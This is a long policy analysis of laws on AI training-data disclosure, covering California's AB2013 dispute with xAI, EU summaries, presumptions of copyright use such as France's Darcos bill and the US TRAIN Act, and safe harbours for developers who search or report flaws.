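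In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), two lawyers who filed a brief supporting California, compare the summary to an ingredient label. They point out that the public knows about the abuse images in LAION-5B only because outsiders could inspect the dataset. That is a good argument for open datasets but a weak one for this law, because those outsiders would have learned from a high-level summary only that the images came from the web.

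### Are the summaries trade secrets?

xAI says that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). There is something to this, as Anthropic's tests of different book mixtures suggest. In its reply brief, xAI argued that even a partial list of sources could show competitors what data to collect.

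xAI's legal argument also has some basis. The US Supreme Court has held that a trade secret can be property, so the government may owe compensation for destroying one. Whether it does depends largely on whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the secret when it developed the information. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that California's law applies to models released before it existed, which helps xAI.

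Open Future thinks that properly completed summaries would reveal no meaningful secrets, because the big developers all train on more or less the same public web. It suspects that companies are reluctant to admit this. Its argument may well hold for crawled pages, but it is less convincing for licensed collections, the proportions in which data sources are mixed, and the filters applied to them. Competitors would most want to copy these, and the EU template's broad ranges and the California law's "high-level" standard leave most of them out.

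xAI's claim therefore depends on how much detail California demands. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted their summaries without apparent difficulty. If the state accepts them, Sokhansanj argues, xAI would probably have to show that its own summary would give away more than theirs. If the state instead insisted on a list that authors could use, it would strengthen xAI's claim that the law takes its property.

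A regulator could receive the detailed version in confidence while the public received an outline. California's SB 53, a separate law on AI safety, partly follows this approach by letting developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. But a developer can abuse such an exception to hide which pirate library it used, since that may also be valuable information it has kept secret. A rule for training data would therefore have to exclude illegal sources from trade secret protection.

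### Three gaps between disclosure and its purpose

Shen and colleagues argue that data transparency laws fail in three ways. One is the specification gap, the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it requires developers to disclose. Someone who wants to avoid models trained on personal data needs only a truthful yes or no, which California requires. An author checking for a particular book needs a look-up service, and an auditor who wants to know whether the data represent a population fairly needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. California and the EU require the same kind of document in all these cases.

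The law requires more of these summaries than anyone checks. Shen and colleagues compare AI summaries with American food labels, which inspired many of these proposals. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later abandoned such testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training data summaries are harder to check because a regulator can buy food and test it but needs the developer's cooperation to see a closed dataset.

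The impact gap arises when a disclosure is accurate and enforced but changes nothing. Customers may not understand a summary, or may have no better model to switch to. Companies may also change their wording instead of their data. When US food makers had to declare sesame, more products listed it, because companies are less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted and personal material works in much the same way.

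Shen and colleagues therefore propose writing summaries for journalists, researchers and other experts who can interpret them for everyone else. AIAL's grades are a modest example of such interpretation, since few customers would read 80 summaries. But customers still can't tell from the grades whether a summary is true.

### What vagueness saves a developer

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, agrees with the builders of open datasets that copyright lawsuits have encouraged opacity. In the running example, the penalty is 100 and the chance of detection for closed data is 0.05. Suppose a precise summary, which names the sources but doesn't let anyone search them, raises this chance to 0.30. A developer that knows about a flaw then expects to pay 30 if its summary is precise and 5 if it is vague.

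The expected penalty for a vague summary has to exceed that difference of 25. If the regulator penalizes only one vague summary in ten, each penalty has to be more than 250. But vagueness is much easier to detect than a flaw, because anyone can read the summary. If the regulator penalized every vague summary, a penalty of a little over 25 would be enough.

For a flaw that would cost the developer $1.5 billion, the equivalent charge is $375 million. The EU's maximum fine reaches that amount for a company with annual sales of $12.5 billion, so if these invented probabilities are roughly right, the Commission could make vague summaries unprofitable for the largest developers. A California court would have to count 150,000 violations at $2,500 each, for example by treating every user as a separate violation. Until regulators impose such penalties, a vague summary remains cheaper for a developer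 with a flaw to hide.

The developer could instead publish a detailed summary that leaves out the pirate library. No one grading the summary could see the omission, so it would come to light only if the flaw did. The chance of a penalty is again 0.05, and the penalty for a false summary would have to exceed 500 to make honesty cheaper. For the $1.5 billion flaw, that is $7.5 billion, which the EU could impose only on a company with sales of at least $250 billion.

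## Presuming use when a developer does not disclose

A vague summary of training data protects a developer because an author who cannot show that a model was trained on their book usually has no case. Lawmakers could change this without fining anyone, by having courts assume that the developer used the book unless it proves otherwise. The European Parliament has asked for such a rule, the French Senate has passed one, and a bill in the US Congress would create one. These rules differ in what triggers the assumption, and the French trigger could penalise developers for being open.

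### How the burden of proof moves

In an ordinary civil case, the claimant has to prove the facts. An author suing over training must show that the developer copied the book, but the evidence is on the developer's computers. If neither side can prove whether the book was copied, the author loses.

Under a rebuttable presumption, the author proves a simpler fact, the court infers from it that the developer used the book, and the developer loses unless it proves that it did not. French copyright law already treats the person named on a work as its author unless someone proves otherwise.

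The presumption costs a developer with good records very little. Suppose an author wrongly accuses a developer of using a book, and the presumption applies. A developer that kept a searchable copy of its training data can disprove the claim for, say, 2. Without any records, it would have to pay the running example's penalty of 100, even though it never used the book.

Under a presumption of use, a developer that copied a book gains nothing by destroying its records, although keeping them doesn't help it either. Under ordinary rules it might gain by destroying them, because claimants can use the records against it, as the authors who sued Anthropic used its book catalogues.

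A presumption of use doesn't establish that the use was illegal. In the EU, a developer can still invoke the copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The exception covers commercial projects if the developer had lawful access to the work and the owner had not opted out. It may not cover training at all, a question now before the EU's Court of Justice in a case about press articles and a chatbot.

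### The European Parliament's resolution

The European Parliament adopted the resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* on 10 March 2026, by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions. The resolution asks the European Commission to propose a presumption that a developer used copyrighted works if the developer has not fully met the resolution's transparency duties. Copyright owners who won in court would also recover their reasonable legal costs from the developer.

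Those duties go well beyond the summary that EU law already requires. Developers would have to list every copyrighted item they trained on, perhaps through a trusted intermediary such as the EU's Intellectual Property Office, which would notify the owners. Parliament doesn't regard this information as a trade secret.

The presumption applies when a developer fails to disclose, so a developer could avoid it by publishing a complete list of the copyrighted items in its training data. But it would be hard to know which items in a web crawl are under copyright. If publishing the whole dataset did not count as full compliance, even the most open developers would face the presumption. The rule also gives no credit for partial disclosure, so a developer that listed 99% of its copyrighted items would be treated like one that listed none.

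The resolution is not binding. The Commission's written reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, does not mention the presumption. The Commission promised to "investigate measures to strengthen the enforcement position of rightsholders" and to consider whether they need other ways to get information. It also recommends that developers voluntarily answer rightsholders who ask about works on particular websites, but a developer with pirated books has little reason to do so.

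### France's Darcos bill

Senator Laure Darcos and five colleagues introduced a French bill in December 2025, after talks between AI companies and copyright owners had failed. The single article of *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) applies to any civil dispute. The court would presume that the provider of an AI model or system had used a protected work if some sign in the system's development, deployment or output made this likely.

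Maurel (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, the National Assembly committee's report on the bill, suggests what could count:

- proof that the developer used pirate libraries
- a model that can recite passages from the work
- output that resembles the work or imitates its author's style

The last of these is weak evidence. Jean Bodart, a deputy whose group supported the bill, pointed out that a model can pick up a style without training on the author's works. Reviews, imitations and quotations might be enough.

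The Conseil d'État, which advises the French government and parliament on draft laws, found that the bill does not conflict with the constitution or EU law. Member states can set their own rules of evidence, and the bill presumes use, not infringement. The Senate passed it unanimously on 8 April 2026, and the Assembly's culture committee approved it unchanged on 2 June.

The full Assembly has since run out of time to examine the bill twice, in June (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale*) and on 19 November (Journal du Net, 2026, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*). The day before the November sitting, the committee adopted a compromise amendment (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). The Senate must vote again if the text changes. In June, Maurel argued that only an unchanged text could become law before parliament breaks for the 2027 presidential election.

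### An open and a closed developer under each rule

In the running example, a flaw has a 0.60 chance of being discovered in open data and a 0.05 chance in closed data. Suppose the flaw is one author's pirated book. The French bill requires some sign that the developer used the book. Suppose such a sign turns up for 40% of the books a closed developer used and 10% of those it didn't. Parliament's rule requires no sign, so suppose 60% of authors sue a closed developer, whether or not it used their books. Disproving a claim costs the developer 2 if it has good records and is impossible if it doesn't.

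| Developer | Expected cost with no presumption | French bill | Parliament's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, used the book | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Closed, used the book | 5 | 40 | 60 |
| Open, did not use it | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Closed with records, did not use it | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Closed without records, did not use it | 0 | 10 | 60 |

Both rules narrow the gap between the developers that used the book, and Parliament's rule closes it. They make secrecy more expensive but leave the open developer no better off than before. Parliament's rule is also very harsh on a closed developer without records, which could owe money to authors whose books it never used.

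The table makes the French bill look better than it is, because it omits the possibility that a disclosure could itself be the sign that triggers the presumption. A developer that admits to using a pirate library gives every author in that library a reason to invoke the presumption. Under the bill, Anthropic's sentence about The Pile could have had the same effect. A developer that publishes its complete data can at least show when an author's book isn't in it. One that names its sources but keeps their contents closed is worse off, because its disclosure triggers the presumption and it then has to search its data for each claimant. A competitor that mentions only "publicly available data" gives authors much less to use.

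*Amendement N°AC9* (Bothorel, 2026), proposed by a deputy who opposed the bill, would have lifted the presumption for developers that meet the EU AI Act's transparency duties. The committee rejected it after Maurel replied that compliance with the Act should not cancel a rule meant to make copyright enforceable. The later *Amendement N° 44* (Thevenot and Genetet, 2026) would have exempted only developers that meet those duties and also train in the EU.

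The committee was right to reject Bothorel's version. A summary that satisfies the AI Act can leave out most of the websites a developer crawled, so the owner of an omitted site would lose the presumption without learning whether the site was used. But the bill still needs some exemption for openness, and a better one would cover developers who let authors search the data for their own works. Such a search could miss altered copies, so a developer should lose the exemption if an author produces strong evidence of use, such as long passages of the work in the model's output.

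### The subpoena in the US TRAIN Act

Senator Peter Welch introduced the Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act in 2024 and reintroduced it in 2025. Under the bill, a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained on their work could request a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, from the clerk of a federal court. The developer would have to provide copies of the training material or records that identify the owner's works in it. If the developer refused, the court would presume that it had copied the work.

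The bill presumes use when a developer refuses to answer a particular question, which makes it fairer to developers than the other two rules. Nobody has to publish a list, and a closed developer can avoid the presumption by answering. Owners would not need to file a lawsuit first, whereas the authors who sued Anthropic could demand its records only after they had assembled a case. An open developer would have little to fear from the subpoena, since its data is already public.

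The bill does less to reveal how a developer got a book. Presuming that the developer copied it doesn't establish whether the copy was bought or pirated, which was decisive in Judge Alsup's ruling.

The presumption also does nothing to deter false answers. In the example, a closed developer that used the book would pay 100 whether it answered truthfully or refused and lost. If it lied, it would pay only if caught, so the penalty for lying would have to be very large.

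### Evidence rules in EU product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including AI systems and other software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

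These rules could help someone injured because of poisoned training data, which other laws handle badly. If a developer did not show its records, a court would presume that its product was defective, though the developer could rebut the presumption.

The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. An author whose book a developer copied can't use it, and neither can someone whose only complaint is that their personal data was in the training set. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects some nonprofits whether or not they publish their data.

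The directive gives a closed developer a reason to keep records but no reason to publish anything early, because the developer only has to produce evidence when a court asks for it.

### Can a developer prove that it did not use a work?

A developer could try to rebut a presumption of use by searching its training data for the work, which is feasible if it kept the data and the work is easy to recognise. Alexandre Rudoni, a lawyer, calls rebuttal an impossible negative proof in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), because the developer would have to show that one work was absent from "billions of parameters". But the developer would search the data, not the model's parameters.

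Béatrice Piron, a deputy who supported the bill, told the committee that a register of training data would be enough. This is a little optimistic, because a register of web addresses doesn't show what each page contained on the day of the crawl, and a novel can appear on a site its author has never heard of. Latombe (2026), in *Amendement N°4*, proposed letting developers use any kind of proof, including technical and contractual evidence. That would help a developer that trained only on licensed collections.

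Some developers must also delete data to comply with a settlement or privacy law. They could keep fingerprints of the deleted files, as LAION did with its images, though these may not match edited copies.

Bodart raised the opposite problem, that a developer could give the judge an incomplete register. To address this, a developer could deposit a dated fingerprint of the register with a neutral body when training begins, so that later changes would be visible. This wouldn't catch a developer that left pirated books out from the start.

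The timing of the French bill is harder to defend. It would apply to lawsuits already under way, and the committee refused to delay it by six months. A developer that trained a model in 2021 can't go back and keep better records, so applying the bill to past training would punish missing records without encouraging better record-keeping.

Companies that build products on other people's models have a similar difficulty. The bill covers providers of AI systems as well as models, and a company that adapts a closed model may never have seen its training data. Maurel replies that such companies can customise and profit from a model, and that exempting them would make the rule easy to evade. If the bill passed, these companies would have a reason to prefer models with published data or to demand guarantees from their suppliers, which could put more pressure on closed developers than authors' own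 lawsuits would.

### Would owners flood the courts?

Rudoni also predicts "copyright trolling", in which claimants sue mainly to extract settlements. He argues that all works in a genre resemble one another, so almost any output could trigger the presumption. Thevenot (2026), in *Amendement N°2*, made a similar objection and proposed requiring several serious and consistent signs. The committee had already rejected the same change. Maurel said it would make authors prove what the presumption was supposed to help them establish.

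Maurel also replied that lawsuits are expensive for authors and that the bill is meant to encourage licences before anyone sues. Two deputies said the prospect of the law had already led companies to negotiate, though neither named a deal. The cost of a lawsuit is likely to deter individual authors more than large publishers and the societies that collect royalties for thousands of artists, which can afford to sue.

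I think Thevenot's objection is right about similarity of style but wrong about other signs of use. If a model recites pages of a novel, that alone should be enough to presume that the developer trained it on the novel. Sad poems in the manner of a famous poet are almost no evidence that the developer used the poet's work, so the law could exclude similarity of style.

### Small developers and Mistral

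Boero (2026) reports in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* that digital companies have warned that some models might leave France, but have not named any. Maurel, a former member of the European Parliament, recalled hearing the same prediction there during debates over making streaming services invest in European productions, but Netflix stayed.

The bill's best-known French opponent is Mistral, which makes its own language models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, opposes the bill on grounds of technological sovereignty, industrial competitiveness and defence, and would prefer a tax, according to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d’auteur* (2026), an automated news summary. Supporters say that Mistral is not the target, and rights holders told deputies that their priority is the large American and Chinese companies. But this assurance is not binding, and one French publisher already accuses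 Mistral of using more than 200 of its books, according to a deputy in the committee debate. SGDL (2026), a French authors' society, stressed in a joint statement with other rights holders that the bill covers European and foreign companies alike.

Small developers would have to produce the same proof as large ones. A company that trains on a small licensed collection could do this cheaply. A volunteer project that trains on a web crawl might have no lawyer and no money for searches, but publishing its data would let claimants do most of the searching.

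Mensch's tax could encourage openness if paying it settled all copyright claims over training, because a developer could then publish its list of books without fear of being sued by their authors. But authors would lose the power to refuse the use of their books. If the claims remained, the tax would only add a cost, and a developer that hid its data would still pay less than one that published it. In its resolution, Parliament opposed a similar idea, a global licence for a flat fee, and wants copyright owners to negotiate their own price.

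## Legal protection for developers who search, report or publish

A presumption of use makes it riskier for developers to stay silent. Lawmakers can also reduce the legal risk of disclosure, as Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that the law creates "perverse incentives" because a company that describes its dataset is more likely to be sued. They suggested that legal authorities could consider a safe harbour for organisations that give regulators and the public "necessary information" about their datasets.

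The proposal is a single sentence in a paper mostly about tracking where data comes from. It doesn't define the necessary information, list the claims that the safe harbour would block, or explain whether a developer that knew about a flaw would qualify. It also doesn't specify who would grant the protection, which matters because a regulator can waive its own fine but not an author's claim for damages.

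Longpre and colleagues also advise developers with compelling business reasons for confidentiality to publish at least aggregate statistics. If aggregate statistics were enough to qualify for the safe harbour, it would protect the kind of vague summary that companies already publish. Requiring full documentation could instead favour large companies, since Longpre and colleagues warn that an overly onerous standard would burden developers with few resources.

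Lawmakers have since written more specific protections, some for developers that search their data for illegal images, some for those that publish information about a model, and some for those that find and fix a violation.

### Searching for illegal images and reporting them

A developer that searches its training data for child sexual abuse material can discover that it possesses something illegal. In July 2025 Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill to protect developers that run these searches. The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, a year to publish a framework for detecting, removing and reporting such images.

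The bill covers only data gathered with automated crawlers or scrapers to train AI. It would not cover a licensed photo archive or pictures that customers upload. It protects companies and nonprofits that make AI systems commercially available, and "data collectors", who specialise in preparing training data. LAION would probably qualify as one.

The framework would include guidelines for regular reports to the police and NCMEC. Following the framework would be voluntary, but the bill protects only work that follows it, so a developer that wanted the protection would probably have to report what it found.

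The bill would require courts to dismiss any suit against a developer "for the detecting, removing, or reporting" of the images. This protection is narrow because it would not block a claim over the earlier decision to collect the data or train on it, even if the developer later scanned the dataset.

*Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), from Senator Cornyn's office, describes a broader protection, under which companies acting in good faith would not be "legally punished for accidentally handling CSAM" that their crawlers had picked up. The bill's text does not clearly achieve this. It bars a "cause of action", which usually means a civil claim, and does not mention prosecutions. This is a serious gap because the risk of a criminal charge is what most discourages developers from searching their data for CSAM.

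A developer would also lose the protection if it:

- engaged in intentional misconduct
- acted with actual malice or gross negligence
- recklessly disregarded a substantial risk of injury
- took part in producing abuse images

These exceptions seem reasonable, though "gross negligence" might worry a developer whose scanner missed a large number of images.

The bill would make searching safer, but a developer that never scans its data would have the same low chance of detection as before. The bill could still prevent unusable reports like Amazon's, because NIST could include the source address of each image in the framework.

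Better reports would have helped the sponsors too. Their announcement cites nearly half a million AI-related incidents in the first half of 2025 as evidence that AI-generated abuse images had proliferated, but Amazon's false matches had inflated that figure.

The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day Cornyn and Kim introduced it. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse.

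Britain has chosen to authorise particular testers in advance. David Hanson, a Home Office minister, explained the problem to the House of Lords in November 2025 in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). The law blocked companies from testing whether an AI model could produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who had not consented, or made such tests very risky, so developers couldn't check whether their safeguards worked.

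The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, lets the government create a defence for people it has authorised to run such tests. Ministers must set out the defence in regulations, which Parliament must approve, according to the UK government's *Supplementary delegated powers memorandum* (2025). Only some parts of the Act came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's note *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

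The British defence is better than the American bill in one respect, because it applies to criminal offences. But a tester needs the government's permission first, and a large company can apply for that more easily than a volunteer project can.

It is also unclear whether the defence could cover a search of training data. Hanson's letter discusses what a model can produce. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives the example of possessing, for testing, a model built to generate abuse images. Neither mentions scanning a dataset, so a developer that wanted to scan one would need regulations that went further than these examples.

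### Publishing information about a model

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would make developers immune from some lawsuits over their models' mistakes if they publish information before anyone has found a flaw.

U.S. Congress' *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) sets out what a developer has to publish before it releases a product:

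- a model card, which describes the training data sources, the tests and their results, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards
- a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance given to human raters

The developer must also give professional users clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failures. It can remove trade secrets from the model specification if they are unrelated to safety and it justifies each removal in writing. The bill contains no such permission for the model card.

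The model card only has to match industry standards and be at least as rigorous as the model cards of the developer's peers. If the rest of the industry describes its sources as "publicly available data", a developer could argue that the same phrase is enough. The bill would then reward the vague wording that California's law already permits.

The immunity applies when a "learned professional", such as a licensed doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. It blocks civil suits over "errors". The bill defines these as false, misleading or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, or a failure to do something the product claims to do. The immunity doesn't protect a developer that was reckless or engaged in wilful misconduct. People who use a chatbot without a professional could still sue.

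A copyright claim over training would almost certainly survive, because the complaint would be that the developer copied a book, not that the model gave a wrong answer. Most privacy claims would almost certainly survive too. If a model reveals somebody's real address, the output is harmful but accurate. The bill never mentions copyright or privacy, and its findings discuss only mistakes in professional services.

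The RISE Act would protect developers from claims over one kind of training data flaw, content that makes a model dangerous. Existing law already handles this kind worst. Suppose an attacker posts documents that end up in a medical model's training data and cause it to recommend the wrong dose of a drug. A doctor follows the recommendation and a patient is injured. The patient could not sue the developer if it had published its model card and had not been reckless.

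The bill also gives developers a reason not to look for such a flaw. A developer that discovers a serious new way its product can fail has 30 days to update its published documents. If it misses the deadline and the delay causes harm, it loses its immunity for that harm. If a developer doesn't test for poisoned data and so doesn't discover the failure, the 30 days don't begin, and it keeps its immunity unless a court finds that it was reckless not to test.

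The RISE Act would have taken effect on 1 December 2025, but PolicySoup's bill tracker page, *RISE Act of 2025*, lists it as still in committee. It too will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it.

### Finding and fixing a violation

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, gives companies that discover their own violations two routes to legal protection.

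The Texas attorney general must give a company accused of a violation 60 days to cure it. If the company fixes the problem, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent another violation, the attorney general can't sue. Otherwise the company owes $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one. The right to cure has no expiry date, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* notes.

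The other route is a defence under which a company can't be held liable if it discovers the violation itself through users' feedback, through tests such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), or by following a state agency's guidelines. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's risk management guidance for generative AI or another recognised framework.

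Read literally, this defence is very generous, because the company doesn't have to report the violation or even fix it, and it loses nothing by looking for violations. The companies Pfaff and Sanchirico describe avoided audits because the results could be used against them, and the Texas defence removes that worry.

It will rarely matter for training data, however. The prohibitions that apply to private developers all depend on intent, such as an intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide. Training data that makes a hiring tool biased is not enough to violate them, because under the law a disparate impact doesn't by itself prove intent. A company is also unlikely to discover its own unlawful intent by testing its model, except perhaps when an employee acted without the company's knowledge.

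Colorado included a similar defence in its 2024 AI law but later dropped it. The law required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems and to tell the attorney general when they found any. A company that found a violation through feedback, testing or internal review and fixed it had a defence if it also followed a recognised risk framework.

Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. *SB 189* (Rice, 2026), a comparison of the two laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that the new version replaces the duty of care, the reports to the attorney general and the defence with a 60-day cure period. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated tools that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers must describe the categories of training data to the companies that use their tools.

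The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the attorney general to give a company time to fix a violation, known as a cure period, only if a fix seems possible. The attorney general can refuse it to a company that violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. The cure provision expires at the start of 2030.

Enforcement may begin after the law takes effect. xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and a federal court ordered the attorney general not to act on violations of that law or its replacement that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine expected xAI to make that request after the replacement passed (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

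A cure period resembles a defence for self-discovery but rewards different behaviour. Suppose a state offered a cure period for training data flaws, and repairing a flaw cost 10. A developer that knows about its flaw can repair it now, or wait and repair it only if the attorney general notices. In the running example, the chance of that is 0.05 for closed data and 0.60 for open data, so waiting costs the closed developer 0.5 on average and the open developer 6, which is cheaper for both than repairing the flaw now.

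Repairs usually cost more after training. If the repair required retraining the model at a cost of 80, waiting would cost the open developer 48 and the closed one 4. The open developer would therefore repair the flaw early, but the closed one still would not.

Colorado's exception for knowing violations doesn't solve this, because it takes the cure period away from a developer that searched, found a violation and left it alone, but not from one that never searched. The 2024 defence at least rewarded searching. The new version is simpler for companies to follow, but it gives them a reason to wait for a notice of violation instead of searching.

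### Telling a data protection regulator

European data protection law already gives companies some credit for reporting their own violations. Article 83 of the GDPR requires regulators to consider how they learned of a violation, and in particular whether the company reported it, when deciding whether to fine the company and how much.

The GDPR doesn't say how large the credit should be. In the running example, a closed developer expects to pay 5 if it hides a flaw, so reporting saves it money only if the credit cuts a fine of 100 by more than 95%. An open developer needs a cut of just over 40%. A regulator might well reduce a fine by that much, but is unlikely to reduce it by more than 95%. The regulator could also respond to the report by ordering the developer to delete the data, and people whose data the developer misused could still claim compensation.

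Germany gives stronger protection to one kind of report. The GDPR requires companies to notify the regulator of a personal data breach, normally within 72 hours, which can force a company to supply evidence against itself. Under Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, the authorities can use such a notice in criminal proceedings (section 42) or in proceedings to fine the company (section 43) only if the company agrees. This is use immunity, much like the protection for pilots who report to NASA, except that the company reports to the regulator under its own name.

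The German rule covers security breaches, such as a leak of customers' conversations with a chatbot. If a developer finds thousands of résumés in its web crawl and tells the regulator, the rule probably doesn't stop the regulator from using what it said. The developer may have had no right to collect the résumés, but nobody has broken into its systems.

### A developer that finds pirated books

Suppose a developer searches its own closed dataset and finds 1,000 books from a pirate library. The table shows how each rule would affect the developer.

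| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| PROACTIV AI Data Act | bill | none, because it covers only child abuse images |
| British testing defence | law, but depends on regulations | none, because it covers only illegal sexual content |
| RISE Act | bill | blocks some suits over bad professional advice, but not over copying |
| Texas defence and cure period | in force | none, because the Texas law doesn't prohibit the copying |
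| Colorado cure period | starts in January 2027 | time to correct a missing description of its data |
| GDPR credit for self-reports | in force | perhaps a smaller fine for any personal data in the books |
| German limit on breach notices | in force | none, because finding the books is not a security breach |

None of these rules reduces what a developer owes authors for copying their books. Under US law, statutory damages for 1,000 books range from $200,000 if the copying was innocent to $150 million if it was wilful. A developer that keeps using the books after its search finds them risks the higher figure.

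The RISE Act could leave a developer that trained on a pirate library worse off, because an honest model card would name the library as a source. In the earlier example, naming sources raised the expected penalty by 25, so the developer would publish an honest card only if immunity from claims by professionals' clients were worth more than that. The developer could leave the library out, but the bill doesn't protect developers from claims based on fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

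Most of these rules limit what a government can do to a developer, but the main threat here comes from private copyright owners. Texas and Colorado can't change that, because copyright is federal law. Colorado's statute also states that complying with it is no defence under any other law. Only Congress could give American developers the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues had in mind, and to do so it would have to limit copyright owners' rights.

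Until then, the developer's cheapest choice is probably to delete the books before training and tell nobody.

### What victims would lose

Immunity for a developer can leave the people it harmed without compensation. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, summarises public comments on AI accountability. Few respondents discussed safe harbours. Senator Dick Durbin opposed exempting AI companies from liability "for the harms they cause", and the advocacy group Global Partners Digital thought liability waivers inappropriate. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy group EPIC objects that people can't sue companies that violate their rights under Colorado's law.

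The objection is strongest against the RISE Act. The patient who received the wrong dose could still sue the doctor, but might recover nothing from anyone if the doctor had relied on the model reasonably.

That objection is much weaker against protecting developers who search their data. If a developer can't be sued for scanning its data, nobody loses a claim over what the data contained. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, which also responded to NTIA, recommended "narrowly-scoped" safe harbours of this kind for companies and researchers that carry out audits in good faith. But a developer gains little from this protection if liability for what it finds can still ruin it.

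Lawmakers could also waive fines but keep liability for compensation, as the US environmental audit policy does. That would suit flaws for which the state is the main claimant, but not the use of pirated books, where copyright holders are.

Another reply is that many victims can't use their right to compensation. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told NTIA that people harmed by AI may lack the information to begin a case, or may not know that anyone used AI. An author whose book is in a closed dataset is in this position. If the penalty of 100 in the running example is money owed to authors, a 5% chance of detection makes their claim worth 5 on average.

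If Congress set a cap of just under 5 on what a developer owes for a flaw it reports, the closed developer would report. Authors as a group would collect about as much as they do now, but each would receive a small payment instead of a small chance of a large one. If Congress also raised the penalty for a hidden flaw to 600, silence would cost the developer 30 on average, so the cap could rise to just under 30 and authors would collect nearly six times as much as they do now.

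The reply doesn't work for authors whose books are in open datasets. They already have a 60% chance of finding the copy, so their claim is worth 60 on average, and a cap of 30 would halve it.

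## What the cases share, and a liability rule built from them

No law yet reduces what a developer owes authors in return for disclosing, so a developer with pirated books in its training data still has good reason to keep quiet. Cartel members, polluters and pilots also had good reason to keep quiet, but many of them report. The table compares the regimes that cover them with the two disputes over open datasets and the newer rules on AI.

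| Case | Who reports | To whom | What is forgiven | What is still owed | Detection without a report | Can claimants use the report? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | outsiders who searched the list | LAION, hotlines and the press | nothing | cleaning the dataset | likely | yes | dataset offline for eight months |
| Books3 | Anthropic, in a research paper | the public | nothing | full damages | unlikely | yes | one sentence led to a $1.5 billion settlement over other books |
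| Cartel leniency | the first member to confess | competition authority | fines and prosecution | customers' losses | unlikely, unless a partner confesses | partly | US discoveries rose after 1993; deterrence is less certain |
| US environmental audit policy | the polluter | the agency that fines it | the punitive part of the penalty | money saved, and repair | depends on inspections | often | thousands of violations reported, mostly paperwork |
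| Aviation reporting | mainly pilots and other staff | NASA | fine or suspension | a violation on record | unlikely | rarely | 126,000 reports a year, which do not measure safety |
| Compulsory summaries | every developer | the public | nothing | all liability for the flaw | unlikely in closed data | yes, but most are too vague | poor grades for the largest companies |
| Presumption of use | a developer facing a claim | owner or court | nothing | damages, if the use was unlawful | unlikely, but silence counts against the developer | yes | none, as no such rule is in force |
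| Protection for searching, publishing or repairing | the developer | varies | some lawsuits or state fines | copyright damages | unlikely in closed data | usually | none yet |

LAION and Anthropic got nothing in return for disclosing, and anyone with a claim could use what they had published. Nobody has yet measured whether the newer AI rules lead developers to admit flaws, and the evidence on what makes people report problems comes almost entirely from cartels, pollution and aviation.

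### Conditions that recur

Few violators report themselves unless they think somebody may catch them. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, counted 338 leniency applications in European cartel decisions from 1996 to 2014, and 54% of them came after the Commission had opened an investigation. Zhou cites an estimate of 80 to 90% for the United States.

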